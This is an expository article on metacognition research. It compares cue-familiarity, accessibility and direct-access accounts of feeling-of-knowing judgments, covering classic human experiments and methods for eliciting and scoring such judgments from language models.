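# Experiments that separate cue familiarity from answer accessibility in language models' knowledge judgments

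## What is the difference between a familiar question and an accessible answer?

A knowledge judgment is an estimate of whether one can answer a question, made without answering it first. Psychologists have studied such judgments in people since the 1960s. Researchers now also collect them from language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text how to continue the text they are given. Much of this work examines how often a claim to know the answer turns out to be true. The basis for the judgment is a separate question, because a person or a model can be right about its own knowledge for several reasons.

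*Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) uses the question "What is the shoe size of the man who assassinated Abraham Lincoln?" as an illustration. The training texts of any large language model mention the assassin, John Wilkes Booth, many times. If none of them gives his shoe size, the model cannot know the answer, yet nearly every word of the question is familiar, and the model can produce plenty of related material, such as Ford's Theatre, April 1865, and the leg Booth broke leaping to the stage. If the model replies that it can answer, the cause may be the familiar words, the related material, or a plausible number that the question brings up. If it replies that it cannot, it may have detected that it has no shoe size stored for Booth, or it may have learned only that questions about shoe sizes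 rarely have recorded answers.

The cue is the question, or the words in it, that prompts the search for an answer, and the target is the correct answer. Cue familiarity is how often or how recently someone has encountered the cue's terms, with or without the answer. Accessibility is how much answer-related content comes to mind and how easily, whether or not that content is correct. Answer accessibility is how readily someone can produce the correct answer. For example, a wrong shoe size that comes to mind increases accessibility but not answer accessibility.

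### The rival accounts

Modern research on the subject starts with *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience* (Hart, 1965), which reports two experiments with 22 and 16 people. Participants first tried to recall the answers to general-information questions, such as which planet is the largest in the solar system. For each question they failed, they predicted whether they would recognize the answer if they saw it. They then took a multiple-choice test, where the options for the planet question were Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Psychologists call this procedure recall-judgment-recognition. The prediction is a feeling of knowing, a judgment that one will later recognize or recall an answer one cannot recall now.

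Participants predicted fairly well whether they would recognize the answers. According to Nelson and colleagues, the dozens of studies that followed typically found that such predictions were reliably better than chance but far from perfect. They fall short partly because of the test itself. With four options, a person who knows nothing is right a quarter of the time, and a person can also arrive at Jupiter by ruling out the other three.

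Hart explained the result by a memory-monitoring process that detects whether an item is in storage even when retrieval fails. This is the direct access account. Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, compares such a monitor to the directory of a computer disk, where a user can check that a file exists without opening it. The monitor would spare people long searches for things they never learned. In a graded version that Hart developed later, the link between cue and target varies in strength. Above a high threshold, the person recalls the target. Between that threshold and a lower one, the person fails to recall it but feels that he or she knows it. Below the lower threshold, the person doesn't have even that feeling. Nelson and colleagues point out that nobody can measure this strength directly. Still, the account makes a strong prediction. If monitoring works independently of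 retrieval, a person who wrongly answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia should still be able to sense that "Canberra" is in memory.

Lynne Reder proposed the cue familiarity account in 1987. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) describe it as the view that a question automatically triggers a quick preliminary feeling of knowing that helps a person choose how to go about answering. This feeling arises before any search of memory, so it can only reflect properties of the question, such as how familiar its terms are. On this account, the Booth question would get a high rating, at least at first glance.

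In Koriat's own proposal, the accessibility account, the judgment comes later, after people have tried to retrieve the answer. The attempt turns up fragments, such as a first letter, an association or a candidate that does not quite fit. People judge from the amount of this material and its intensity, meaning how easily it came, how vivid it is and whether it keeps recurring. Koriat sums up the inference as "If nothing comes to mind now, nothing will come to mind tomorrow." The account depends on the assumption that people cannot tell directly which fragments are correct, so wrong ones raise the judgment as well.

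The target retrievability account also starts from partial content, but only correct partial content counts. Schwartz and Metcalfe (1992) tested it against cue familiarity in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*. This account and Koriat's agree when most of what comes to mind is right, but differ on questions that attract wrong answers. Koriat and Levy-Sadot asked Israeli participants which US state Yale University is in. Nobody gave the right answer, 42% gave a wrong one, and the wrong answers covered at least nine states. Participants who gave no answer still had an unduly strong feeling of knowing, as expected if wrong content also counts. Koriat also objects in principle that target retrievability explains how people know that they know by assuming that they already know which of their fragments are correct.

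Cue familiarity and accessibility are both cue-based accounts. "Cue" is broader here than in "cue familiarity" and covers any sign from which a person infers that an answer is in memory, including signs that appear only during the search. Because direct access is a third account, evidence against one of the three does not by itself show which of the other two is right. The two cue-based accounts can also be combined. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose that familiarity acts early and determines whether a search seems worthwhile, and that the amount of accessible content matters mainly once the question is familiar enough to start one.

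### Why accuracy and correlation cannot decide

Hart took the accuracy of the judgments as a sign of monitoring, but Koriat argued that a crude rule can also be accurate. Suppose a person faces 100 questions and predicts later recall whenever any answer comes to mind. Fifty questions bring up nothing. The other 50 bring up an answer, and 45 of those answers are right. If the same things come to mind at the later test, 45 of the 50 positive predictions and all 50 negative ones come true. The person is right 95 times out of 100 without inspecting any memory trace. If the 50 questions that bring up answers are replaced with misleading ones, for which only 10 of the answers are right, the same rule produces 40 wrong predictions out of 50 positive ones.

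On this account, accuracy depends on the share of correct answers among those that come to mind and on how closely the content available now resembles the content available later. Both are properties of the memory and the questions, and neither requires insight into what is stored. Koriat (1995) tested this in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* by sorting general-knowledge questions according to how often they bring any answer to mind and how often that answer is right.

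Correlations between judgments and familiarity are also hard to interpret. A famous person's name and the main facts about that person appear in many of the same texts, while an obscure person's name and the facts about them are both rare. Judgments will be higher for the famous person, but every account above predicts this, because the name is more familiar, it brings up more content, more of that content is correct, and the answer is more likely to be in memory. A larger sample of ordinary questions does not help, because these factors rise and fall together across such questions.

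Experiments can separate familiarity from accessibility by crossing the two factors, so that familiar terms occur both with and without an accessible answer. People, places or events invented for the experiment help supply the unusual combinations.

| | Correct answer accessible | Correct answer not accessible |
|---|---|---|
| Terms familiar | "What is the capital of France?" | "What was John Wilkes Booth's shoe size?" |
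| Terms unfamiliar | A question about an invented person, after brief teaching of that one fact | A question about an invented person nobody has described to the model |

Most everyday questions fall in the top left or bottom right cell, where the accounts agree, so the other two cells are needed to tell the accounts apart. If judgments follow familiarity alone, the Booth question should receive a higher rating than the question testing the newly taught fact about the invented person, and if they follow answer accessibility, the order should reverse. The bottom left cell is the hardest to fill cleanly because teaching a fact about a person requires mentioning the person's name, and each mention makes the name slightly more familiar.

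Even a perfect version of this table can't separate accessibility from target retrievability, because its columns concern only the correct answer, whereas Koriat's account concerns content of any kind. The top right cell can include both questions for which the model retrieves nothing and questions for which it confidently retrieves a wrong answer. Only the accessibility account implies that the wrong answer should raise the model's judgment of its knowledge. Testing this requires another comparison, which varies the amount of wrong content while the model still can't retrieve the correct answer.

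These experiments look for a dissociation, in which a manipulation changes the judgment but not the ability to answer, or the reverse. Schwartz and Metcalfe found both kinds with word pairs. Showing people the cue words beforehand raised their feeling of knowing without improving recall, while having them generate the targets instead of reading them improved recall without raising the feeling of knowing. These results are evidence against the view that the feeling of knowing depends on how retrievable the target is. They are weaker evidence against the accessibility view, as Koriat and Levy-Sadot note, because manipulating the correct target does not manipulate everything that comes to mind.

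### Collecting a judgment from a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The prompt, which is the text a user gives the model, affects its reply but doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of texts, does change them, so its effects carry over into later conversations. An experimenter can therefore raise familiarity either by putting terms in the prompt just before the question or by training the model on texts that contain them.

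Hart collected judgments only on questions people had failed, a restriction that model experiments usually drop. Koriat objects that the restriction can reveal the experimenter's knowledge to the participant, because a person who answers "Liechtenstein" and is then asked for a judgment can guess that the answer was wrong. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by asking the model for the answer in one conversation and whether it knows the answer in another. It includes every question, so the model's score also covers questions it answers easily and is not directly comparable with scores from people.

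The judgment itself can take several forms, which Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, review. The simplest is a spoken rating: the model writes "yes", or "80 percent". Researchers can also look beneath the written word. Before a model produces a word it assigns a probability to each possible next token, a token being a word or piece of a word. If the prompt asks "Can you answer this question correctly?", the judgment score is

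J = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.30 and "no" has 0.10, J is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. The remaining 0.60 belongs to other tokens and is left out of the calculation. J gives more detail than the answer "yes" alone, since a J of 0.51 and a J of 0.99 would normally both produce that answer.

In a third method, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether the model's answer will be correct. The probe's input is the model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing the question. If the probe predicts well, the activations contain information about correctness. A probe alone cannot show whether the model uses that information when it gives its own judgment.

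### Scoring the judgment

Raw agreement, the share of questions on which a model says "yes" before a correct answer or "no" before a wrong one, is the obvious score, but it misleads when the model knows most of the answers. Suppose a model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and says "yes, I know" to 95% of all the questions at random. It says yes to 855 of the 900 questions it gets right and 95 of the 100 it gets wrong. Its agreement is 855 + 5 = 860, or 86%, though its judgments contain no information about which answers are correct. A second model with the same 900 correct answers says yes to 720 of those questions and only 20 of the 100 it gets wrong. Its agreement is only 720 + 80 = 800, or 80%, though it is better at judging which questions it can answer.

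Type-2 d′ corrects for the general tendency to say yes. It needs two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of correctly answered questions to which the model said yes, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of wrongly answered questions to which it said yes. Then

d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0, 0.8 becomes 0.84 and 0.2 becomes −0.84. For the random judge both rates are 0.95 and d′ is 0. For the selective judge the rates are 0.80 and 0.20, and d′ is 1.68. Park and colleagues treat values near 0.5 as low sensitivity and values near 1 as moderate. The correction is exact only if the evidence behind the judgments follows bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, which is an assumption and may fail.

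Park and colleagues tested three commercial models on short trivia questions. Google's Gemini 3 Flash had the highest raw agreement, 90.71%, but the lowest d′, 0.68. It answered 92.68% of the questions correctly and said yes to 96.34%. If it had said yes to every question, its agreement would have been 92.68%, higher than its actual agreement.

AUROC, the other common measure, is computed from J and needs no cutoff between yes and no. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correctly answered question has a higher J than a randomly chosen wrongly answered one, so chance level is 0.5. Suppose three correctly answered questions have J of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two wrongly answered ones have 0.7 and 0.3. The correctly answered question has the higher J in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. If all five scores rose above 0.5 but kept their order, every judgment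 would be yes and AUROC would still be 0.83.

Neither measure shows what a judgment is based on. A model could give a high J to every question with familiar terms and a low J to every other question, without using an answer. On equal numbers of questions from the top left and bottom right cells of the table above, its AUROC would be 1. Adding the same number from each of the other two cells would lower it to 0.5.

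## How did psychologists make questions familiar without teaching the answers?

Psychologists changed one possible basis for a judgment at a time to find out which one people used. In cue priming, people encounter a question's terms beforehand but not the answer. In target priming, they see all or part of the answer, while the question stays as unfamiliar as before. If people judge whether they know an answer by cue familiarity, cue priming should raise their judgments even when they can't answer any more questions than before, and target priming should help them answer questions without making them more confident that they can.

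### Rating words before a quiz

Lynne Reder, who proposed the cue familiarity account, used cue priming in *Strategy Selection in Question Answering* (1987) and *Strategic Control of Retrieval Strategies* (1988). Participants first judged how frequent various words were, and some of those words later appeared in general-information questions. For example, a person who had rated "golf" and "par" might later be asked for the golfing term for one stroke under par. The answer, "birdie", never appeared in the rating task. Koriat and Levy-Sadot report that rating the words made people more likely to say, in quick judgments, that they knew the answers, but no better at recalling or recognizing them.

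Reder also timed the judgments. People could say whether they knew an answer considerably faster than they could begin saying the answer. When they answered without giving a judgment first, they took about as long as the judgment and the subsequent answer took together. We would expect this if people make a rapid judgment about whether they know the answer every time they answer a question, even when no one asks them to.

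### Practising arithmetic

Researchers who use quiz questions can't know how often a participant met the terms before the experiment. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) avoided this problem by using arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, whose answers few people know by heart. Participants saw the same problems repeatedly and gradually learned some of the answers. Each time, they had 850 milliseconds to choose between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. They then had 20 seconds if they had chosen to calculate, but only 1.4 seconds to begin their answer if they had chosen to retrieve, which is too little time to calculate it. They earned far more for retrieving a correct answer in time than for calculating one.

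When participants chose to retrieve an answer, they usually could. Reder and Ritter then varied how often participants saw a whole problem independently of how often they saw its parts. They also added problems that combined practised numbers with a different operation, so that someone who had practised 25 + 39 might see 25 × 39 for the first time. Participants chose to retrieve as often on these new problems as on the practised ones, although they did not know the answers to the new ones. Across the experiments, exposure to the parts of a problem predicted the choice to retrieve better than knowledge of the answer did.

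In the first experiment, many participants always chose to retrieve the answers to addition problems and then quickly added the numbers. The second experiment therefore replaced addition with an invented operation called sharp. To solve 24 # 16, one adds the tens digits (2 + 1 = 3), adds the units digits (4 + 6 = 10), and multiplies the product of the two sums by 3, which gives 90. Participants practised 18 problems over 200 trials, half with multiplication and half with sharp, and were again misled by problems whose operation had been switched.

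Another explanation of this result is that a participant who mistakes 25 × 39 for 25 + 39 may already have begun to retrieve 64. The choice would then rest on an answer, though a wrong one, much as the accessibility account allows. Schunn, Reder and colleagues (1997), in *To Calculate or Not to Calculate*, designed an experiment to rule this out. They analysed data from 20 of 25 students, excluding four who hardly ever chose to retrieve and one who did not finish. Each student saw 16 problems, each 7 to 28 times. For four of these problems, on an average of five of every seven presentations, the screen went blank as soon as the student chose between retrieving and calculating, and the next problem followed. These four problems therefore became familiar while the students had little chance to learn the answers. Students knew the answers on only 9.6% of trials with these problems, against 25.9%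 for the ordinary problems.

Students nevertheless chose to retrieve more often as these problems became more familiar. The number of times they had seen a problem and made the choice predicted their later choices, even after Schunn and colleagues controlled for how often they had answered it. When total exposure time was equal, whether students had usually answered a problem had no detectable effect on their choices. In a second experiment, familiarity still had this effect after 24 hours, so the effect does not depend on having seen the problem recently.

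This is good evidence that people don't need to retrieve an answer to feel that they know one, but the experiment didn't completely separate familiarity with the question from knowledge of the answer. Students answered the special problems on two of every seven presentations and then saw the correct result. The measure of total exposure also included time spent answering and studying the answer, so problems with equal total exposure could still differ in exposure to the question alone.

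Schunn and colleagues also built a computer model to show how familiarity could produce such choices. In the model, numbers, operations, whole problems and answers are nodes in a network. A problem on the screen activates the nodes for its parts, and each of these nodes divides its activation among the problems that contain it. The activation of the most active problem node determines the feeling of knowing before activation reaches any answer.

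Suppose each number belongs to two problems, each operation belongs to nine, and all links are equally strong. If every part starts with 50 units of activation, each number sends 25 units to each of its problems, but the operation sends only about 5.6. A practised problem receives 25 + 25 + 5.6 = 55.6 units. If the operation changes, the practised problem's node still receives 50 units from the two numbers. The feeling of knowing is therefore almost as strong as before, even though the answer is different.

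When Schunn and colleagues grouped each participant's trials by predicted probability, the model accounted for 85% of the variance in the choices from Reder and Ritter's second experiment. Much of this fit came from giving each participant a separate threshold for choosing to retrieve, because the model still accounted for 54% after the researchers shuffled each person's predictions across trials. The rest came from the history of each problem, but a good fit does not rule out other explanations.

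Students in this task could also choose to retrieve an answer as a gamble, without quite believing they knew it. In the first experiment by Schunn and colleagues, a correct retrieval earned 50 points and a correct calculation earned 5. Students calculated multiplication problems correctly about 90% of the time, so calculation earned about 4.5 points on average, and retrieval earned more if its chance of success exceeded 9%. The students were more careful than this scoring required, and about two-thirds of their attempted retrievals were correct.

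Later recordings of brain activity are consistent with an early judgment but do not show whether it rests on familiarity or on knowledge of the answer. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic task with 35 people while measuring electrical activity at the scalp. In the main comparison, which used data from 19 of them, activity differed between successful retrieval trials and calculation trials from 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared. Paynter and colleagues think this difference reflects how fluently a person perceives a familiar problem. However, people both chose to retrieve more often and were right more often on frequently repeated problems. Problems with switched operations could have separated familiarity from knowledge, but the study included too few of them to analyse in the brain recordings.

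### Word pairs and a double dissociation

Word pairs let an experimenter control both the cue and the target. Participants study pairs of unrelated words, and later see the first word of a pair (the cue) and try to recall the second (the target). In the Schwartz and Metcalfe experiments from the previous section, participants first rated the pleasantness of words on a list that included half the cues. They then studied the pairs, reading some targets and generating others. People usually remember a word better if they had to produce it themselves, for instance from a few of its letters.

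The pleasantness ratings raised the feeling of knowing but not recall, while generation raised recall but not the feeling of knowing. These results are more convincing together than either would be alone. An insensitive recall test could explain why the ratings did not affect recall, but generation did change recall in the same experiments. Likewise, generation's lack of effect on the feeling of knowing is not because everyone gave the same judgment regardless of condition, since the pleasantness ratings changed those judgments.

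Results with general-information questions were less consistent. In Schwartz and Metcalfe's third experiment, participants tried to recall the answers before any priming. Priming the questions and priming the answers both raised the feeling of knowing. A fourth experiment, which corrected difficulties in the third, found an effect only for priming the questions. The evidence overall favors cue familiarity, but it does not show that priming the answers never affects the judgment.

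In *The Influence of Near-Threshold Priming on Metamemory and Recall*, Jameson, Narens, Goldfarb and Nelson (1990) primed the answers to general-information questions by flashing them so briefly that people could barely perceive them. The flashes improved recall but did not raise the feeling of knowing. If that feeling measured how close an answer was to being retrievable, the flashes should have raised it too. But they may have helped mainly with answers that people then recalled, and done little for those they still could not recall. In that case, an effect on judgments about the unrecalled answers would be hard to detect.

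### Repeating the cue with different targets

Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim (1993), in *The Cue-Familiarity Heuristic in Metacognition*, varied both cue repetition and memory for the target in one design. In their first experiment, 30 participants studied two lists of word pairs. They then tried to recall the targets from the second list and gave a feeling-of-knowing judgment when they failed.

In the four conditions, a pair in the second list could be an exact repeat of a pair in the first list, the same cue with a similar target, the same cue with an unrelated target, or two new words. The word pairs in this table are invented examples, but the recall figures are from the experiment.

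| Pair in the first list | Pair in the second list | Times the cue appeared | Share of second-list targets recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| table – doctor | table – doctor | 2 | .39 |
| table – surgeon | table – doctor | 2 | .33 |
| table – river | table – doctor | 2 | .17 |
| candle – river | table – doctor | 1 | .19 |

People recalled more targets when they had studied the same pair twice or had first studied the cue with a similar target. Studying the cue with an unrelated target first did not help. The judgments were higher in all three of these conditions, where the cue was repeated, than in the condition where it appeared once.

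The last two rows are the most informative comparison. Participants recalled almost the same share of targets in both, .17 and .19, but gave higher judgments when they had seen the cue twice. Between the first and third rows, recall differed by more than a factor of two, but judgments did not rise with it. Both comparisons are hard to explain if people make these judgments by sensing the strength of the stored target.

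Two features of the design leave room for doubt. Participants judged only the targets they had failed to recall, which were 61% of targets in the first condition and 83% in the third. The first condition had therefore lost more of its best-remembered pairs before the judgments began, which could hide an effect of target strength. It is harder to explain the last two rows this way, since their failure rates were nearly equal. But in those rows, repeating the cue made it more familiar and also attached an additional wrong answer to it. A person who sees "table" after studying both "table – river" and "table – doctor" may think of "river".

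### When people should say "don't know"

If a familiar question makes people feel they know the answer, it should also make it harder for them to notice when they don't. Glucksberg and McCloskey (1981) tested this in *Decisions About Ignorance*. Participants studied statements, some of which explicitly said that a fact was unknown, such as that nobody knows whether John owns a chair. They later answered questions about the facts and could respond "don't know."

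Participants took longer to say "don't know" about facts they had read were unknown than about facts nobody had mentioned, and they more often gave a definite answer by mistake, even though the explicit statement had supplied the correct response. Koriat and Levy-Sadot cite similar results by Klin, Guzman and Levine (1997), and take both studies as a sign that people use a lack of familiarity to decide that they do not know something. People can easily dismiss a question about something never mentioned, but when a question sounds familiar they have to search further, and they may make mistakes as they do.

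The finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that better information about one's own ignorance always improves the judgment. But it does not isolate cue familiarity, because people can also retrieve the statement that a fact is unknown. A person who remembers John and the chair but forgets the word "unknown" has retrieved misleading content.

*Cue familiarity and 'don't know' responding in episodic memory tasks* (Hanczakowski, Pasek and colleagues, 2013) reports seven experiments that distinguished more carefully between memory and the decision to answer. They used Schwartz and Metcalfe's pleasantness ratings. In the first three experiments, a total of 96 participants each rated 180 words, including 30 that later served as cues. They then studied 66 word pairs for 2.5 seconds each. For each of the 60 pairs that counted, they saw the cue and tried to recall the target, then tried to pick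 it out from three words. They could say "don't know" at either step.

In the first experiment, participants also rated, from 0 to 100%, how likely they were to recognize the target. The average rating was 51% for primed cues and 43% for unprimed cues. Hanczakowski and colleagues collected this rating for every cue, whether or not the person had recalled its target, which avoided the uneven selection of items described above. Across the three experiments, participants said "don't know" in the recognition test on 29% of trials with primed cues and 34% with unprimed cues.

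Participants said "don't know" less often with primed cues because priming made them more willing to commit to an answer. It barely changed what they could recognize. In the third experiment, which tested whether priming helped them remember more, participants chose one of the three words even when they had just said "don't know". They were right 69% of the time with primed cues and 68% with unprimed cues.

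This experiment also shows what familiarity does to the scores introduced earlier. Hanczakowski and colleagues computed type-2 d′, here from people's decisions to volunteer or withhold an answer, and found no significant difference: 1.02 with primed cues and 1.10 with unprimed ones. They also computed a measure of the general readiness to answer,

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)]

where H and F are the hit and false-alarm rates as before, with volunteering an answer counting as a "yes". A lower c means a greater readiness to answer. It was −0.35 with primed cues and −0.09 with unprimed ones. For a person with exactly these average scores, priming would raise the share of right answers volunteered from about 74% to 81%, and the share of wrong answers from about 32% to 44%. Familiarity can thus inflate judgments about right and wrong answers alike while leaving d′ nearly the same. An experimenter who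 looked only at d′ would miss the effect.

Priming could have made participants more confident or lowered the confidence they required before answering. In a fourth experiment, 32 participants reported their confidence in each forced choice. Average confidence was 60% with primed cues and 55% with unprimed cues. The confidence level at which people started to volunteer answers did not differ significantly, which suggests that priming raised confidence without changing how much confidence people required.

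The last experiment tested whether the cue has to be present for priming to have an effect. Participants again picked the studied word from three options, but in one condition the cue did not appear on the screen. Without the cue, priming had no significant effect. People said "don't know" on 38% of trials with primed cues and 39% with unprimed ones. With the cue present, the figures were 33% and 38%. We would expect this pattern if the familiar cue itself affects the decision, but the evidence is only suggestive because the effect of priming did not differ significantly between the two conditions.

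### When people notice why a question feels familiar

A person who remembers having just rated the word "golf" could attribute its familiarity to the rating task and ignore that feeling. Bernstein (2005) describes similar findings for word recognition. People process a word faster when they have just been shown it, and this ease makes the word feel familiar. People who are aware of the first showing attribute the familiarity to it, while those who are unaware of it tend to think they remember the word from the earlier training.

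Participants in these experiments judged where a word came from, not whether they knew the answer to a question, so the results show only that such discounting is possible. Discounting would weaken cue priming when the earlier exposure is obvious and easy to connect with the question. Participants were aware of the pleasantness ratings, which still raised the feeling of knowing, but they had little reason to think about them during the memory test. If a study finds that a conspicuous prime has no effect, the added familiarity and the correction for it may have cancelled out. To test this, an experimenter would have to vary how noticeable the exposure is, or ask participants afterwards whether they connected it with the question.

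### Does familiarity act through what comes to mind?

The main objection to cue priming is that it may bring answers to mind as well as make the question familiar. People who have seen "golf" and "par" beforehand may also think of "eagle", "bogey" or "birdie" when they read the question. Their feeling of knowing would then rise because more answers come to mind, as the accessibility account holds.

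Koriat and Levy-Sadot point to two cases where making the question more familiar may also have brought possible answers to mind. In Brown and Bradley (1985), people had a stronger feeling of knowing the capital of a US state after seeing the names of other cities in that state. The names may have made the state more familiar, or they may have served as candidates for the capital. In the fourth experiment by Metcalfe and colleagues, cue priming increased both the correct and the incorrect answers that participants gave.

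The results of Hanczakowski and colleagues show the same pattern on a small scale. In their fourth experiment, participants recalled 11% of targets with primed cues and 6% with unprimed cues, and they said "don't know" on 80% of primed trials and 88% of unprimed ones. By subtraction, wrong answers also rose with priming, from about 6% to 9%. In the first three experiments combined, recall was 18% with primed cues and 16% with unprimed ones, a difference too small to show up reliably in any one of them. The common claim in this literature that cue priming leaves recall unchanged is therefore only approximately true.

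Priming could have produced the extra answers in several ways. Participants rated the cues before they studied the pairs, so a primed cue may have made its pair easier to learn. Priming may also have made people search longer. In the first three experiments, they took 4.2 seconds to say "don't know" to a primed cue and 3.7 seconds to an unprimed one. Or people may have thought of the same answers in both conditions but been more willing to report them when the cue was primed. Hanczakowski and colleagues could not tell these possibilities apart for recall, because they would have needed a test in which people must always produce an answer.

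If longer search is the reason, both cue-based accounts are part of the explanation. Familiarity leads people to keep searching, they retrieve more material, and that material strengthens the feeling of knowing. Koriat and Levy-Sadot propose a similar combined account.

Some results are hard to explain by accessible content alone. In a fifth experiment by Hanczakowski and colleagues, with 48 participants, half of the recognition trials had no recall attempt before them. On those trials people still said "don't know" less often with primed cues (30%) than with unprimed ones (37%), so the effect doesn't depend on what an earlier recall attempt left in memory. But a recognition test displays possible answers, and a familiar cue might make one of them seem to fit better. The arithmetic studies are the strongest evidence for a judgment that comes before retrieval, because participants had to choose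 a strategy within 850 milliseconds and their choices tracked their exposure to problems they had rarely answered. That finding may not apply to people who have already searched their memory and failed.

Unchanged recall does not rule out accessibility, because on Koriat's account people also base their judgments on fragments that come to mind, which the recall score may miss. If judgments rise without a matching rise in recall, that is evidence against direct access as the only basis of the judgment. To show that familiarity affects the judgment without accessible content, an experimenter also has to measure wrong and partial answers, or vary them directly, as Koriat did with strings of letters.

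## How did psychologists vary what comes to mind?

Blake (1973) had people memorize three-letter strings and predict whether they would recognize them. The share of positive predictions rose from 32% when people recalled no letters to 73% when they recalled two. But Blake made everyone report three letters, guesses included, and counted only the correct ones. Koriat pointed out that such a result can't show whether wrong letters also raise the judgment, as the accessibility account predicts.

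### Counting right and wrong letters

In 1993 Koriat repeated the task but let people leave out letters they didn't remember. Thirty students each saw 40 strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After each string, they named the ink colors of words for 18 seconds as a distraction, then reported as many letters as they could. Each correct letter earned a point, but one wrong letter cancelled all the points for that string, so guessing was risky. Students then estimated, from 0 to 100, their chance of picking out the string from eight options, and took that test.

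The students always tried to recall the latest string, with no question or cue word to prompt them. Cue familiarity therefore can't easily explain why they gave some strings higher judgments than others.

| Letters reported, right or wrong | Average judgment | Strings recognized |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

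Koriat then compared strings for which students had reported the same number of correct letters but different numbers of wrong ones. When students had reported more wrong letters, the average judgment was higher in 19 of 20 comparisons, while recognition was lower in 15 of 19. On two occasions a student reported all four letters of the previous string instead of the current one, and the average judgment in these cases was 90.

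The comparison works only if the number of correct letters stays constant, because students who report more wrong letters usually report fewer correct ones. Without this control, the average judgment fell from 68 with no wrong letters to 39 with three. On its own, that decline might suggest that people detect their own errors.

Judgments based on the total number of letters reported can still be accurate, because 88.8% of the letters that students reported were correct. Koriat measured accuracy with gamma, a correlation based on pairs of strings in which a student recognized one and missed the other. Gamma excludes ties and equals the share of the remaining pairs in which the recognized string had the higher judgment minus the share in which it had the lower one. It runs from −1 to 1, and when there are no ties it equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

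Koriat divided each student's judgments into high and low at the median, and their gamma correlation with recognition averaged .55. A rule that predicted recognition whenever a student had reported three or more letters reached .58. That figure covers only 27 students, because three others never reported fewer than three letters. For the same 27, the judgments gave .51. An observer who counted the letters, without knowing which were right, could therefore predict recognition about as well as the students could. If the students could also check whether the string was in memory, they should have done better than the count, unless they used that information poorly.

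Correct letters raised students' judgments somewhat more than wrong ones did. When students reported four letters, their judgments averaged 88.6 if all were right and 82.0 if some were wrong. Direct access or target retrievability could explain this difference, but Koriat explains it by the greater ease with which correct letters come to mind. In a second experiment, 24 students memorized five-letter strings, and he timed how soon they began to report them. Fully correct reports began sooner, and with the number of letters held constant, judgments averaged 43 after fast starts and 39 after slow ones. People could therefore use speed as a clue to correctness, but the experiment does not establish that speed explains the whole advantage of correct letters.

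A third experiment tested knowledge of a word's meaning instead of its letters. Another 24 students learned made-up words that each stood for a Hebrew word with a pleasant or unpleasant meaning. When they couldn't recall a translation, they could say whether its meaning was good or bad, or abstain. When they chose, they were right 67% of the time, so they knew something about the missing words. But their knowledge judgments depended much more on having an impression of the word than on whether the impression was correct. The judgments averaged 50 when the impression was correct, 47 when it was wrong and 35 when they abstained.

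Koriat treats these results with caution because they are correlational. He did not control how many letters came to a student's mind, and a strong feeling of knowing might make people search longer and so find more letters. However, reports were faster when judgments were higher, which is not what a longer search would produce.

### Questions that mislead

People who have just written down three letters may also feel obliged to give a higher judgment than people who have written none. Koriat avoided this problem in 1995 by using other people's answers to estimate what a question brings to mind. He gave 36 students 95 general-knowledge questions and calculated, for each question, the share of students who gave any answer and the share of those answers that were right. Fourteen students answered when asked who the first Roman emperor was, but none said Augustus. Only six answered when asked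 for Bob Dylan's original family name, and all six correctly said Zimmerman.

Students who could not answer a question still gave higher judgments if many of their fellow students had answered it. This held when Koriat matched the questions on the share of answers that were right. In that comparison, the students were not reliably better at recognizing the answers to the questions they gave higher judgments.

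The accuracy of the judgments depended on the kind of question. Gamma was .69 for questions that drew mostly right answers but −.05 for misleading questions, which drew mostly wrong ones. On the misleading questions, the higher half of students' judgments averaged 94%, but students recognized only 31% of those answers, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

Koriat had expected the relation between judgment and recognition to reverse, but it had only disappeared. He suspected that the four-option test left too little room for scores below chance. A few people might also have had good reason to give high judgments on misleading questions, as someone who had lived in Canberra would if asked for the capital of Australia. In a second experiment, he therefore gave 30 new students only five seconds to judge each question and told them not to search for the answer. The recognition test offered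 two options. For the questions in the first two rows below, the wrong option was a common mistake from the first experiment.

| Answers the question usually brings to mind | Average judgment | Answers recognized | Gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly right | 76.1% | 73.3% | .31 |
| Mostly wrong | 76.4% | 43.9% | −.18 |
| Few of any kind | 58.7% | 45.1% | .02 |

This time the relation reversed for misleading questions. The reversal was weak on average, but 24 of the 30 students showed it. It depends partly on the test, because a student with a strong impression of a wrong answer will find that answer among the options. The average judgments are harder to explain by direct access. They were almost identical in the first two rows, although recognition differed by 29 percentage points. They differed by 18 points in the last two rows, where recognition was almost the same.

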